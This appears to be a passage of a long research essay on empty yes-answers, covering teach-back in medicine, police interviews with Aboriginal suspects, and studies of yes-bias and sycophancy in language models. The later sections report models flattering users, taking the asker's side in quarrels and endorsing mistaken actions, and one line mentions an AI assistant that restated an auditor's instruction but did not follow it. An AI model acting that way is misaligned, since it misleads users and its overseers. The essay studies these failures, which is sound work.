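The first comparison overstates the benefit of teach-back, because patients had just rehearsed answers on the same four subjects with a nurse. The phone call is a better test, and by then the advantage had shrunk by about half. The researchers also did not assign patients at random, and the teach-back group got one and a half times as much conversation, so some of the benefit may have come just from hearing the information twice.

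Reviews of teach-back are broadly favourable. In *Teach-back*, Talevski, Wong Shee and colleagues (2020) judged the method effective in 19 of 20 studies, but rated only four studies as strong. In one of those four, a randomised trial of 408 emergency patients with low health literacy, teach-back improved patients' understanding of medicines, self-care and follow-up. But *Teach-back* also notes that most studies measured learning immediately. In a study of people with diabetes, teach-back improved immediate recall but made no difference two weeks later.

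The count of 19 is also somewhat too high. The review lists a trial at a telephone health service as having improved callers' confidence and knowledge of services. *A stepped wedge cluster randomised trial of nurse-delivered Teach-Back*, the report of that trial, found no main effect of teach-back on these secondary outcomes after accounting for changes over time. It found only weak evidence of improvement, among callers with inadequate health literacy.

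*Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* (Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı, 2026) reviewed nine randomised trials with 1,299 participants. The best evidence was on how parents gave medicines. In a 2008 trial by Yin and colleagues, 5.4% of parents who received a package including teach-back got the dose of a daily medicine wrong by more than 20%, compared with 47.8% of the other parents. Fewer of them also departed from the prescribed treatment (9.3% against 38%).

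Yin's package also included simple written materials, pictures and a dosing syringe, so we can't tell how much teach-back contributed. Two of the nine trials compared teach-back with another good way of teaching. In one, adding teach-back to a visual aid did not significantly improve how much toothpaste parents used for their children. In the other, a small diabetes trial, teach-back was not clearly better than multimedia lessons. These results suggest that some of teach-back's apparent benefit comes from better teaching in general.

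Teach-back would still be useful as a check on understanding even if it didn't help patients remember. A doctor who asks a patient for an explanation and gets a wrong one learns that the patient doesn't understand.

Some patients dislike teach-back. *Scoping Review of Adult Emergency Department Discharge Interventions* reports better comprehension but lower satisfaction across seven studies, and patients in one study found teach-back "condescending". Teach-back can also raise people's confidence without raising their knowledge. In *The Use of Teach Back at Hospital Discharge to Support Self-Management*, a feasibility study, stroke patients who received teach-back felt more confident a week later than other patients that they understood their medicines. However, they did not know significantly more about the medicines and were no more likely to take them as prescribed.

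### Understanding, agreeing and doing

A patient can pass teach-back by repeating the clinician's words, so AHRQ warns against accepting an answer that only repeats the explanation. The judge in Ngakyunkwokka similarly doubted a suspect's understanding of the caution because the suspect had explained it in words the officer had just used.

A patient who says "Yes, I understand" may be able to repeat an instruction but not follow it. Patient Care Online's *Drug Labels Spell Trouble for Patients* reports that in a study of drug labels, 70.7% of patients with low literacy could correctly state the instruction "Take two tablets by mouth twice daily", but only 34.7% could show how many tablets that made in a day. MDedge's *literacy affects drug label reading* reports that one in five patients with adequate literacy also counted out the wrong number.

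Some people who failed the counting test might still have taken the medicine correctly, because someone who takes two tablets at breakfast and two at supper never needs to work out that this makes four. Asking patients to act out a whole day's doses would have been fairer.

People can also know what to do and still get it wrong. In *Health Literacy–Informed Communication to Reduce Discharge Medication Errors in Hospitalized Children* (2024), Carroll, Johnson and colleagues randomly assigned 198 parents and other caregivers to ordinary discharge advice or to a package of pictures, teach-back and practice with a syringe. Two or three days later, the caregivers reported the dose and sent a photograph of the syringe they had filled. In the group that received the package, 93.4% reported the right dose, but 30.4% had drawn up the wrong amount, compared with 54.2% of those given ordinary advice.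 Most of the errors in the package group were small, and only two caregivers in that group were more than 10% off.

Those caregivers presumably wanted to give the right dose. Other patients understand an instruction but disagree with it, or agree but can't carry it out. One of the Yolngu patients in Darwin said she had $30 left for food after her accommodation was paid for. Even if she could explain a kidney diet perfectly and wanted to follow it, she might not have been able to afford the food.

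People can also follow an instruction without understanding the reason for it. Cass and colleagues describe a 24-year-old man with chronic kidney disease whose family left a long consultation knowing that he should take his tablets but believing that his disease had been cured. He could have taken the tablets every day on trust, but he would have had little reason to continue once he felt well, or to move to Darwin when he needed dialysis.

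This may be why teach-back affects knowledge more reliably than it affects later outcomes. *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease* (Rosa, Nardin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and found fairly consistent improvements in knowledge, self-care and adherence to treatment, but mixed results for hospital readmissions, which can happen even when a patient does everything right.

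The caution differs from a medical instruction because it gives the suspect a choice, and neither choice shows whether he understood the caution. A suspect who understands his right to silence may still decide to talk, and one who does not understand it may stay silent because he is frightened.

Understanding, agreement and action therefore each need a separate check. An explanation in the person's own words is evidence of understanding. To find out whether a patient agrees, a doctor has to ask what she intends to do and make it easy for her to refuse, though she may still say what she thinks the doctor wants to hear. To find out what she did, the doctor needs something like the photograph of the syringe. The AI assistant in Shin's example restated the auditor's instruction correctly, and only the action log showed that it had not followed the instruction.

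## Which ways of asking make a yes more reliable?

Teach-back works because the doctor knows the right answer and can tell when the patient's explanation is wrong. A police officer asking about a stabbing usually doesn't know the answer, so he needs to ask in a way that makes an empty yes less likely, or check the yes afterwards.

### The Anunga guidelines

In 1976, Justice Forster of the Northern Territory Supreme Court rejected typewritten records of police interviews with several Aboriginal suspects. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial Regulation of Aboriginal Confessional Evidence* describes his ruling, R v Anunga, as the culmination of a number of similar cases. In it, Forster gave police nine guidelines, which Yehia (2012) reprints in *Admissibility of Admissions*. All but the ninth, which is about replacing clothes that police take for examination, bear on whether police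 can trust a yes.

| Guideline | What police should do | Cause of yes-saying it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Interpreter | Have one present unless the suspect is as fluent in English as an average white person of English descent | Not understanding the words |
| 2. Support person | Where practicable, have a "prisoner's friend" present, someone the suspect has confidence in | The questioner's power |
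| 3. Caution | Explain it simply, then ask the suspect to say what each phrase means | Not understanding the words; the form of "Do you understand?" |
| 4. No leading | Avoid suggesting an answer by wording, manner or tone of voice | The form of the question; the questioner's power |
| 5. Other evidence | Keep looking for independent proof, even after a full confession | None, but it tests a yes that police already have |
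| 6. Comfort | Offer meals, drinks and use of the lavatory | The questioner's power; wanting the talk to end |
| 7. Fitness | Don't question people who are ill, drunk or tired, or go on for unreasonably long | Least effort; wanting the talk to end |
| 8. Stopping | Help a suspect who asks for a lawyer, and stop if he doesn't want to answer | Wanting the talk to end |

Forster's examples of a suitable prisoner's friend included mission superintendents and the owners and managers of stations (large farms), who might have as much power over a suspect as the policeman did. In Butler (1991), Justice Kearney said that the friend should be independent of the police and hard to intimidate, and that the suspect alone should choose him. A relative can also add to the pressure, as one did in Gene Gibson's case.

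The guidelines rest on Forster's professional judgment, which drew on his own observation and on evidence he had heard in numerous cases, according to the Australian Law Reform Commission. They are not binding, so a court may admit an interview that breaks them or exclude one that follows them. The legal questions are whether the suspect spoke voluntarily and whether it would be fair to use what he said.

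Police have not followed the guidelines consistently. Yehia cites research from 2004 that found police in remote parts of the Territory were reluctant to use interpreters. In *Dumoo v Garner* (1997), a constable explained the right to silence and got "yeah" and "no" in reply. Forster had called that kind of check inadequate two decades earlier. Nobody had told the suspect what a prisoner's friend was for. In *R v Bara*, Kearney (1998) dealt with another interview in which police had departed from the guidelines and given an incomplete caution.

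### The shop interview, asked differently

Suppose the officer in the invented case again interviews the young man, who said yes both to being at the shop and to being at home.

The interviewer says that he wasn't there on Friday, that "no" and "I don't know" are good answers, and that the man should correct him if he gets something wrong. He then tests this by asking, "If I said you rode here on a horse, what would you say?" The man says no, he walked.

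The officer says, "Tell me about Friday night, starting from when it got dark," and waits. After several seconds the man says he was at his aunty's place and went out for smokes. The officer waits again, then says, "You went out for smokes. Tell me more about that." The man says he walked to the shop with his cousin, but it was shut.

The officer has waited until now to ask something narrower: "After that, did you go back to your aunty's, or somewhere else?" The man says he went back. Half an hour later the officer asks, "Did you stay at your aunty's the whole night?" and the man says no, he went to the shop. That afternoon the officer talks to the cousin and finds out when the shop closed.

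The officer has learned what he wanted to know, that the man was at the shop. But this time the man brought up the shop himself, and he also mentioned a cousin and a locked door, which the officer can ask other people about. Researchers have tested some of these steps much more thoroughly than others.

### Telling people they can say "no" or "I don't know"

Interviewers use the term "ground rules" for instructions like the officer's. *The use of ground rules in investigative interviews with children* (Brubacher, Poole and Dickinson, 2015) reviewed 21 experiments with children aged 3 to 13. Fifteen tested the rule that "I don't know" is an acceptable answer, but only two tested telling children to say when they don't understand.

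Just stating the "I don't know" rule seems to do little. In two experiments with children aged five and under, it had no effect. In another, 6- to 10-year-olds who heard the rule said "I don't know" more often but were no more accurate. Children who practised the rule usually did better, with benefits found in four of the five articles that reported on practice. In the fifth, one person taught the rules and another asked the questions. A very thorough explanation can also work without practice. One team spent 20 minutes showing 3- to 5-year-olds a fox puppet in situations where it should say "I don't know", and the children's later answers were more accurate.

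Training children to say "I don't know" can make them too cautious. When Gee, Gregory and Pipe trained 9- to 13-year-olds this way, the children gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. In a second experiment, the trainers also encouraged correct answers to ordinary questions, and wrong answers fell without a drop in right ones.

The rule about saying when you don't understand matters most for the police caution. Peters and Nunez taught children over three sessions to notice confusing questions, and 91% of them then asked the interviewer to rephrase at least one complex question, compared with 52% of other children. These results are promising, but police can't give a suspect three training sessions before reading him his rights.

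Saying "I wasn't there" may be the easiest rule for an interviewer to add. Mulder and Vrij found that it reduced wrong answers to misleading questions among children aged 4 to 5 and 8 to 10, whether or not they had also heard the "I don't know" rule. This fits the role of trust in Gudjonsson and Clark's model. But an officer who has watched CCTV footage of the event can't honestly imply that he knows nothing about it.

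Practising ground rules also helps adults. Earhart, Brubacher and colleagues (2024), in *Practicing ground rule instructions assists adults in reporting experienced events*, interviewed 117 adults about a meaningful event from their lives, such as a wedding or a funeral. The interviewers deliberately got details wrong and used obscure words such as "crebrity", which means frequency. People objected or asked for clarification 46% of the time if they had heard no rules, 57% if they had heard the rules, and 66% if they had also practised them. Only the difference between practice and no rules was statistically significant.

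Even with a researcher who had no power over them, adults without instructions let more than half of the faulty questions pass, and with practice they still let a third pass. The researchers could not check whether the stories were accurate. In an earlier experiment by Ali and colleagues, which used a film, the rules helped people deal with faulty questions but did not improve their overall accuracy, which was already about 90%.

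Hamilton, Brubacher and Powell examined 70 transcripts of real interviews with Aboriginal children about alleged sexual abuse. Practising the "I don't know" rule, but not merely stating it, affected how much the children used it. This agrees with the experiments, but interviewers were not randomly assigned to practise the rule, so those who did may have been more skilful in other ways.

*Effects of interviewer support on children's memory and suggestibility* (2019) combined 15 experimental studies and found that children went along with suggestive questions less often when the interviewer was supportive than when she was neutral or unsupportive. The effect was moderate, and it runs against the expectation that children would give a friendly interviewer more empty yeses to please her. The review's conclusion about accuracy applies to noncontingent support, meaning warmth that does not depend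 on what the child says, and not to the support of an officer who smiles only when he hears a yes.

### Open questions and silence

The NICHD protocol, named after the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development, is a widely used plan for interviewing children. *Forensic Interview Techniques in Child Sexual Abuse Cases* lists its ten phases. The interviewer introduces herself, explains the ground rules, gets to know the child, and has the child practise describing a neutral event. She then asks for a free account of what happened. Later she asks focused questions, but only about things the child hasn't mentioned, and follows them with more open prompts. In a revised version, the interviewer gets to know the child before explaining the rules.

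*Practical Guidelines for Conducting Investigative Interviews with Aboriginal People* (Powell, 2000) recommends much the same order for Aboriginal adults and children. In its sample exchange, the officer says little more than "yeah", "oh" and a puzzled "Nick?", while the witness describes an angry man, a rifle and a threat to kill. Powell thinks that nods, murmurs and silence are likely to work better than spoken questions with Aboriginal people. She bases this on professional judgment rather than a test, reasoning that audiences in traditional Aboriginal society respond to stories this way.

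Silence is hard to interpret, however. Powell points out that a person who says nothing may be thinking, ashamed, or forbidden by custom to discuss the matter. He may also hope the officer will return to easier yes/no questions. A suspect may be using his right to silence, in which case an officer who waits for an answer pressures him to give it up. Powell suggests asking why the person isn't talking and what would make it easier. She also advises interviewers to explain their own long pauses, for example by saying they need time to think.

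Research on nonsense questions supports asking open questions, but the evidence from interviews is less decisive than the guidelines suggest. *The accuracy of using open-ended questions in structured conversations with children* (2019), a systematic review from the Norwegian Institute of Public Health, says that "more research is needed to draw firm conclusions". *Interviewing Indigenous adults* (2025) examined 45 police interviews with adults reporting childhood sexual abuse in a northern Canadian territory with an Indigenous population. Open questions drew out the most details. However, the question types classed as productive had a fairly small advantage, at 0.29 of a standard deviation, and the researchers counted details without establishing whether they were true.

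In Hamilton and colleagues' transcripts, Aboriginal children most often disclosed abuse after an open prompt, but they spoke the most words in response to suggestive ones. An interviewer who judged her questions by how much the child talked would therefore have chosen suggestive prompts, which are riskier.

Interview methods that work with other children may not work as well with Aboriginal children. For *The effects of practice narratives in interviews with Australian Aboriginal children* (2017), Powell, Hamilton and Brubacher staged a 30-minute event for 64 children in three remote communities and interviewed them a day or two later. Half the children first practised telling a story about something else, which has consistently helped non-Aboriginal children. The practice made no detectable difference to how accurate or informative these children were.

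Answers to open questions can also leave things out. *Effects of the narrative elaboration technique and open-ended rapport* notes that young children's free accounts tend to be accurate but short on detail, and may not be enough for a court if the child is the only witness. *Children as Alibi Corroborators for Adults* cites evidence that children are more likely to disclose minor transgressions when asked yes/no questions than open ones. For example, a boy who doesn't mention breaking a window when asked about his afternoon may admit it when asked whether he broke it.

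### Offering a choice

When an officer needs a detail that the witness hasn't volunteered, he can ask "Was it day or night?" instead of "Was it night?", but experts disagree about whether this helps. Powell cites research by Sigelman and colleagues in which vulnerable people answered either/or questions more accurately than yes/no questions. She also reports Eades's objection that asking someone simply to pick an answer is not normal in Aboriginal culture.

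The choice question has the practical advantage that "yes" is not a sensible answer to it, so an officer who hears one knows that something has gone wrong. However, someone who hasn't understood the question can still pick one of the options. Brubacher and colleagues describe an experiment in which Rohwer, Kloo and Perner hid a toy in a box and asked children aged 2 to 7 what it was. Children who had no idea what the toy might be were very good at admitting it. But when they had first seen two toys, one of which then went into the box, 70% of the younger children's responses were guesses, compared with 6% among the six- and seven-year-olds.

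Offering a choice may therefore replace an empty yes with a guess, which is harder to notice. Powell advises following any choice or yes/no question with an open one, such as "Tell me why you think it was night." The witness then has to give information that was not in the question.

### Asking the reverse later

An officer can test a yes by asking the opposite question later, as questionnaire designers do with reversed items. Judges sometimes use contradictions in a similar way. In Echo (1997), a Northern Territory judge took a suspect's conflicting answers about the caution as a sign that it had bewildered him, even though he could hold a conversation in English.

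Suppose the young man says yes to 95% of true suggestions and 90% of false ones, and that his answer to one question doesn't affect his answer to the next. He will say yes both to having been at the shop and to having been at home instead about 86% of the time. When he does, the officer should ignore both answers. If he says yes to the shop and no to being at home, the officer's estimate of the chance that he was at the shop should rise from 50% to about 68%. The first yes alone would have raised it only to about 51%.

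In a real interview, the first answer will probably affect the second. A man may repeat his first answer to seem consistent, or change it if he thinks the officer didn't like it. Memon and Vartoukian found that children gave more correct information when an interviewer repeated open questions, but less when she repeated closed ones. So an officer who has to return to a subject would do better to ask for the story again than to repeat a yes/no question.

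Reassurance may not stop people changing their answers when a question is repeated. Powell recommends telling them that a repeated question doesn't mean they should change their answer, but when Geddie and colleagues told 3- to 6-year-olds something similar and had them practise, it made no difference. Giving a specific reason for repeating the question may work better. In an experiment by Howie and colleagues, some children heard that the interviewer had a sore hand and couldn't take notes. The younger ones then changed fewer right answers to wrong ones, and children of all ages corrected more of their mistakes. A police officer's reason would have to be true, as "I want to make sure I wrote that down properly" often is.

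### Checking elsewhere

Forster's fifth guideline told police to keep investigating after a confession. He wrote that courts had rejected the confessions of two earlier suspects, Nari Wheeler and Frank Jagamala, partly because police had not done this. Outside evidence is useful whatever made the person say yes. An autopsy ruled out Gibson's statement that he had killed a man with a car, without anyone first having to work out whether he had been confused, tired or afraid.

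A yes that matches outside facts is much weaker evidence if the officer supplied those facts. If he asks, "You hit him with a pole, didn't you?" and the suspect says yes, finding a pole at the scene doesn't show that the suspect knew about it. Open questions make later checks more informative because the record shows who mentioned the pole first. Powell adds that extra details give police more leads but also more chances to record a mistake, so an officer with strong corroboration can ask for fewer.

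Some yeses can't be checked against anything outside the interview. CCTV may show where a man was standing, but not whether he understood that he was free to say nothing. Police still need him to explain the caution in his own words to find that out.

### Getting interviewers to change

Most of these methods require habits that officers find hard to form. *Investigative interviewers' perceptions of their difficulty in adhering to open-ended questions* (2006) reports that most interviewers use too few open questions even after intensive training.

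Longer training can help. Price and Roberts (2018), in *The Effects of an Intensive Training and Feedback Program*, followed twelve people who interviewed children about alleged abuse and neglect in a large Canadian city. Over eight months of classes and extensive weekly feedback, the interviewers came to use more open prompts and obtain more information. Few officers in a small outback station are likely to get comparable training, but it is much easier to add an instruction to a form telling them to say, "I wasn't there, so correct me if I get it wrong."

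### What changes answers most

The best comparison of instructions with question wording is in *Developmental Differences in Children's Learning and Use of Forensic Ground Rules* (Brown, Lewis and colleagues, 2019). The researchers interviewed 99 children, 44 of whom had intellectual disabilities, a week after a staged lesson on first aid and safety. Every child practised three ground rules and was then interviewed under the NICHD protocol, which uses mostly open questions. In this part of the interview, 85% of what the children said was correct. The interviewers then asked 16 suggestive questions, and accuracy fell to 59%. Among children with moderate intellectual disabilities, it fell from 77% to 39%.

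Less than an hour earlier, all these children had practised saying "I don't know" and correcting the interviewer, so the rules did not make suggestive questions safe. But the 26-point drop overstates the effect of wording. The researchers asked the suggestive questions after the children had said everything they could remember, and they chose which details to ask about. Answering "I don't know" also probably lowered a child's score, because the researchers divided correct answers by all the questions asked. The study had no group that heard no rules, so we can't tell how much worse the children would have done without them.

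Other experiments suggest the same. Changing the form of the nonsense questions made a large difference even without special instructions. In Ali and colleagues' film experiment, ground rules helped people handle faulty questions that offered an answer to accept or choose, but not those that made them recall one. This suggests that instructions mainly reduce the errors that closed questions cause, and that an interviewer who asks open questions needs instructions less.

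Changing the question therefore seems to affect answers most. Instructions have a smaller effect, which depends heavily on practice. Checking an answer against other sources doesn't change it, but can show that a particular yes was false, even when the officer asked the question badly.

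## Do language models have a general bias towards yes?

Researchers can test a language model for yes-saying much as they test people, by asking it opposite questions or questions whose answers they already know. They can also start a new session for each question, so that the model has no earlier answer to stay consistent with.

The results depend on what the researchers ask. When models have to choose between fixed answers, some lean towards yes and others towards no. When users describe their own opinions or behaviour, models tend to take the user's side.

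### One-word answers

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, suspected that models might agree too readily because they learn from text written by people. He tested five models on 37,975 variations of questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. Each question came in five wordings, which for a contract clause would be:

| Wording | Question | Answer that means "valid" |
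|---|---|---|
| Neutral | What kind of clause is this, valid or void? | Valid |
| Yes/no | Is this clause valid? | Yes |
| Agreement | Do you agree that this clause is valid? | Yes |
| Negated agreement | Don't you agree that this clause is valid? | Unclear |
| Disagreement | Do you disagree that this clause is valid? | No |

A model that responded only to the clause would give equivalent answers to all of these, except perhaps the ambiguous "Don't you agree". A model with a bias towards yes would answer yes to "Is this clause valid?" more often than it chose "valid" in the neutral wording.

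In English, the opposite happened. OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the first option in 2,129 of 3,394 neutral questions, but said "yes" to only 1,249 of the yes/no versions. The other four models also shifted towards "no". When the question used "Do you disagree", "no" meant agreement, but four of the five models still said "no" more often than they had chosen the second option in the neutral wording. Braun concluded that the models lean towards the word "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement.

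The figures for "Do you disagree" don't support this conclusion. Answering "no" to that question amounts to choosing the first option, so the number of "no" answers should be compared with how often the model chose the first option. GPT-4o would have said "no" 2,129 times if it had been consistent, but it said "no" 1,476 times. All five models said "no" less often than consistency required, and therefore said "yes" more often.

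"Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?" are opposite questions, like "Are you usually happy?" and "Are you usually sad?", so an unbiased model should say yes to half of them overall. By this measure, four of the five models Braun tested leaned towards yes. They said yes to between 60% and 65% of the questions, while GPT-4o said yes to 49%.

That isn't strong evidence of a bias towards yes either, because "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" is an awkward question. Llama 3.1, a small model from Meta, answered yes to 67% of the "agree" questions and 59% of the "disagree" ones, much as if it couldn't distinguish between them. Llama 3.3, a larger Meta model, clearly could, answering yes to 38% of the "agree" questions and 92% of the "disagree" ones.

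The safer conclusion is that all five models became less likely to endorse the first option when the question stopped offering a choice. This may partly have corrected an earlier error, because the neutral wording always named the same option first, and a model that favours the first option would have chosen it too often. Braun reports that correct "no" answers often increased more steeply than incorrect ones.

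The results in German and Polish followed no clear pattern. In German, switching to the yes/no wording more than tripled the number of "no" answers from a Mistral model but reduced the number from GPT-4o by 24%.

### Leaning in both directions

A bias towards yes is easier to see in questions with known answers. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on short reasoning problems. For example, if Savir is probably going to be at a party, is it true that he might be there? The correct answer is yes. If he might be there, is it true that he probably will be? The correct answer is no.

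One study measured bias as a model's accuracy on questions whose right answer is yes minus its accuracy on questions whose right answer is no. A model that always answers yes scores +1, and one that always answers no scores −1. Fifteen models leaned towards yes and fourteen towards no.

Even closely related models leaned in different directions. The smallest version of Alibaba's Qwen 3 scored +0.84. A version about seven times larger scored −0.57, the next size up scored +0.28, and the largest scored −0.17. Two of the stronger models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored +0.10 and −0.25.

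The smallest Qwen model got 54.8% of the questions right, slightly more than guessing would. It said yes to about 94% of the questions where yes was correct and about 90% of those where it was wrong. These rates are almost the same as those assumed for the young man in the police station, so the model's yes, like his, is little evidence that yes is the correct answer.

Hasan and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could. The same models might do better with it on.

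A small change in wording had a large effect on some of the better models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered yes to 23.5% of questions beginning "Is it incorrect that" or "Is it invalid to conclude that". When the same questions began "Is it not correct that" or "Is it not valid to conclude that", it answered yes to 84.5%. Opus 4.7's rate rose from 10% to 66.4%.

The researchers counted most of the extra yeses as errors, because the two wordings are logically equivalent. But a barrister who asks "Is it not correct that you were there?" expects a yes, and takes it to mean that the witness was there. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity. If the models read the question this way, many of their yeses were reasonable, though they were also following a hint about which answer the questioner expected, as the Persian preschoolers did when asked about their colouring. So a model can have little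 overall preference for yes and still respond strongly to a leading question.

### Questionnaires

Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models the same personality questionnaire as their human sample. Response bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% of the variation between people. Some models tended to agree whatever the item said, and others tended to disagree. Five models gave the same number for every item.

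As with people, the percentage describes how much the models differ in their bias, not how large the bias is. It is high partly because the models' estimated personality traits differed little, and most were near the middle of the scale.

More capable models were less biased. Across the personality questionnaire and a set of risk-taking tests, the ten commercial models were on average about half as biased as the 46 publicly downloadable models. Among the downloadable models, size alone made little difference. The commercial models were typically no more biased than the median person on questions about agreeableness and conscientiousness, but about twice as biased on openness and extraversion.

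Meyer and colleagues argue that sycophancy doesn't explain this pattern, because a tendency to please should push every model towards agreement. The questionnaire also gives little sign that agreeing would please anyone. The model rates statements such as "I worry about things" without being told which rating anyone hopes for.

Models may also differ from people in how much of a rating scale they use. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), 37 models answered workplace questionnaires in the role of real Lithuanian employees. The models' ratings varied less from item to item than the employees' own (standard deviation 0.79 versus 1.19). A model can therefore rate cautiously without leaning towards agreement or disagreement.

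### When agreement becomes sycophancy

Research on sycophancy usually examines how models respond to a user who has shown what they think. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), an influential early paper by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, covered cases in which a model gives up a correct answer to match the user's opinion or repeats the user's mistake.

These cases are fairly easy to measure because the questions have right answers. But a model could pass such a test by never changing its answer. Sinha's *SycoBench-600* therefore measures both whether models resist a user's wrong suggestions and whether they accept correct ones.

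It is harder to define sycophancy when there is no agreed right answer. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose three conditions, all of which a reply must meet:

1. The user has revealed a belief, a preference or a view of themselves.
2. The reply moves towards it.
3. In doing so, the reply sacrifices accuracy, independent judgement or a correction that the user needed.

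Suppose a woman tells a model that she is putting all her savings into her cousin's restaurant because it is a safe investment. If the model replies that it is kind of her to support her cousin, that reply may only be polite. If the model then helps her plan the transfer without mentioning that restaurants often fail, it probably meets all three conditions, even if everything it says is true.

Li and colleagues suggest asking whether a knowledgeable, honest and objective adviser would have said something materially different. This is a sensible question, but reasonable people will often disagree about the answer. Most researchers have instead compared models' responses with something easier to observe, such as what other people said.

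### Taking the user's side

The best-known comparison is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). It tested eleven models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Google's Gemini, and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

The 49% seems to be a difference in percentage points. On general requests for advice, people affirmed the user's action 39% of the time, and the average model was 48 points higher. The Decoder, a technology news site, also reads the results this way and gives a range of 38 to 55 points above the human figure. If this is right, the models affirmed users' actions more than twice as often as people did.

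These rates count only replies that clearly endorsed or clearly rejected what the user had done. For the median model, that was 885 of the replies to 3,027 requests for advice. So models endorsed the user in nearly nine out of ten replies that took a clear position, not in nearly nine out of ten conversations.

The human answers were also crowdsourced, and strangers online have little reason to spare anyone's feelings. A friend giving the same advice in person might have been much more agreeable.

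Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged the writer to be at fault in every post chosen. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. This figure does not by itself show favouritism, since a model answering at random would also have sided with about half the writers. To show favouritism, researchers need to know how the model would have responded to the other person in the quarrel.

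In the same paper, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model designed to be either sycophantic or not. Those who talked to the sycophantic one rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to make amends. They also thought its answers were better. The model's agreement misled users about themselves, whereas gratuitous concurrence in a police interview mainly misleads the questioner about someone else.

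### Taking both sides

The same research group created ELEPHANT, a set of tests for what they call social sycophancy, meaning excessive protection of the user's self-image. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used an early version to compare eight models with people who had answered the same requests for advice. The models offered emotional reassurance in 76% of replies, compared with 22% for people. They used hedged or indirect language in 87%, compared with 20%, and accepted the user's framing of the problem in 90%, compared with 60%.

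None of these behaviours is necessarily wrong. A person whose father has just died may need reassurance. The user's framing is also often sensible, and people themselves accepted it 60% of the time.

A later test in ELEPHANT provides stronger evidence, because it works like a reversed item. ELEPHANT takes a quarrel from the Reddit forum and rewrites it from the other person's point of view. In one pair, the first version comes from a 15-year-old who is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and the second comes from the mother, who asks whether she was wrong to go. A model that tells both that they did nothing wrong has favoured whoever was asking.

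Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave 1,000 of these pairs to ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They tested whether models behave differently on their public websites than through programming interfaces, which developers use to send text to a model directly. DeepSeek cleared both parties in 82.3% of pairs through the programming interface and 43% on its website. ChatGPT, by contrast, cleared both parties 24 percentage points more often on its website.

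A model that answered at random would clear both parties in a quarter of the pairs, so DeepSeek's results are well above chance. But a model could clear both without favouring the person telling the story. Sometimes neither party has done anything very bad, and the models had to give a one-word verdict. A model might also be lenient towards everyone, not just the person telling the story. Researchers could separate leniency from favouritism by describing each quarrel in the third person and checking whether the model becomes stricter.

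Reasoning before answering may help. In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a short project published by the training organisation BlueDot, Wang reports that DeepSeek R1, which reasons before it replies, took both sides less often.

Klem and Peters also tested longer replies for reassurance, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing. With all four measures combined, three of the models were more sycophantic on their websites. ChatGPT's rate rose from 63.6% to 81.6%, Claude's from 45.4% to 63.8%, and Gemini's from 47.1% to 57.4%. DeepSeek's fell from 68.3% to 60.5%. One possible reason for the increases is that companies give the website versions extra instructions to be warm and supportive, but Klem and Peters couldn't test this.

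The difference matters for the rest of the research. Klem and Peters cite a review of 113 studies, 96% of which relied mainly on programming interfaces, so the results of those studies may understate how readily chatbots agree with ordinary users. Companies also change these products often, so the exact figures may not hold for newer versions.

### A bet with a friend

Sycophancy doesn't seem to be a single trait, because a model can rank high on one test and low on another. Gemini was the most sycophantic model on a test of agreement with factual claims and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT.

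Ben Natan and Tsur (2026), in *Not Your Typical Sycophant*, tried to isolate the effect of the user's stake in the answer. They told a model that the user and a friend had made a bet. The user had said, for instance, that Kilimanjaro is taller than Everest, and the friend had said the opposite. They then asked the model who had won. The user was right in exactly half of the bets, so an unbiased model should choose the user half the time.

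The study used 100 factual questions and asked each version 50 times. Gemini 2.5 gave the bet to the user in about 56% of cases and GPT-4o in 53%, compared with 45% for a Mistral model and 43% for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Claude hardly ever chose the user when the user was wrong, but it also chose the friend about 17% of the time when the user was right.

All four models also tended to favour whichever answer came last. A researcher who always put the user's answer second would have mistaken some of this for sycophancy.

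The researchers then dropped the bet. The user now reported a single answer, either their own or their friend's, and asked "Am I right?" or "Is my friend right?" All four models said yes more often about the user's answer than about the friend's, including Claude and Mistral, which had favored the friend in the bet. For one of the four, the difference was within the margin of error.

Ben Natan and Tsur suggest that some models overcompensate when siding with the user would harm someone else. This is possible, but the second test also changed the form of the question. In the bet, the model had to choose between two answers, whereas in the second test it saw only one and could say yes. Waterman's experiments with children suggest that such a change can have a large effect. To find out which change was responsible, the researchers could keep the bet, mention only the user's answer, and ask "Did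 I win?"

### Why both kinds of result can be true

A model can lean towards no in a questionnaire and still be sycophantic in conversation, because a conversation can reveal which answer the user wants. For example, "I wrote this clause, and I'm sure it's valid. Am I right?" shows that the user wants a yes, while "Is this clause valid?" gives no such hint. Researchers could test this by giving the same model both versions and comparing how often it says yes to each.

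The length of the answer doesn't explain the difference. Models gave one-word verdicts in the both-sides test and in answer to "Am I right?", but still tended to favour the user.

The agreeable answer also isn't always yes. Someone who asks "Was I wrong to shout at her?" usually hopes to hear no. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a user says "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you." This reply contradicts the user's statement, but it is still the agreeable answer. A researcher who only counted yeses would miss this, or even count it as evidence of independence. Mildren's jury direction includes the same point about witnesses, who may say no to a question that invites a no.

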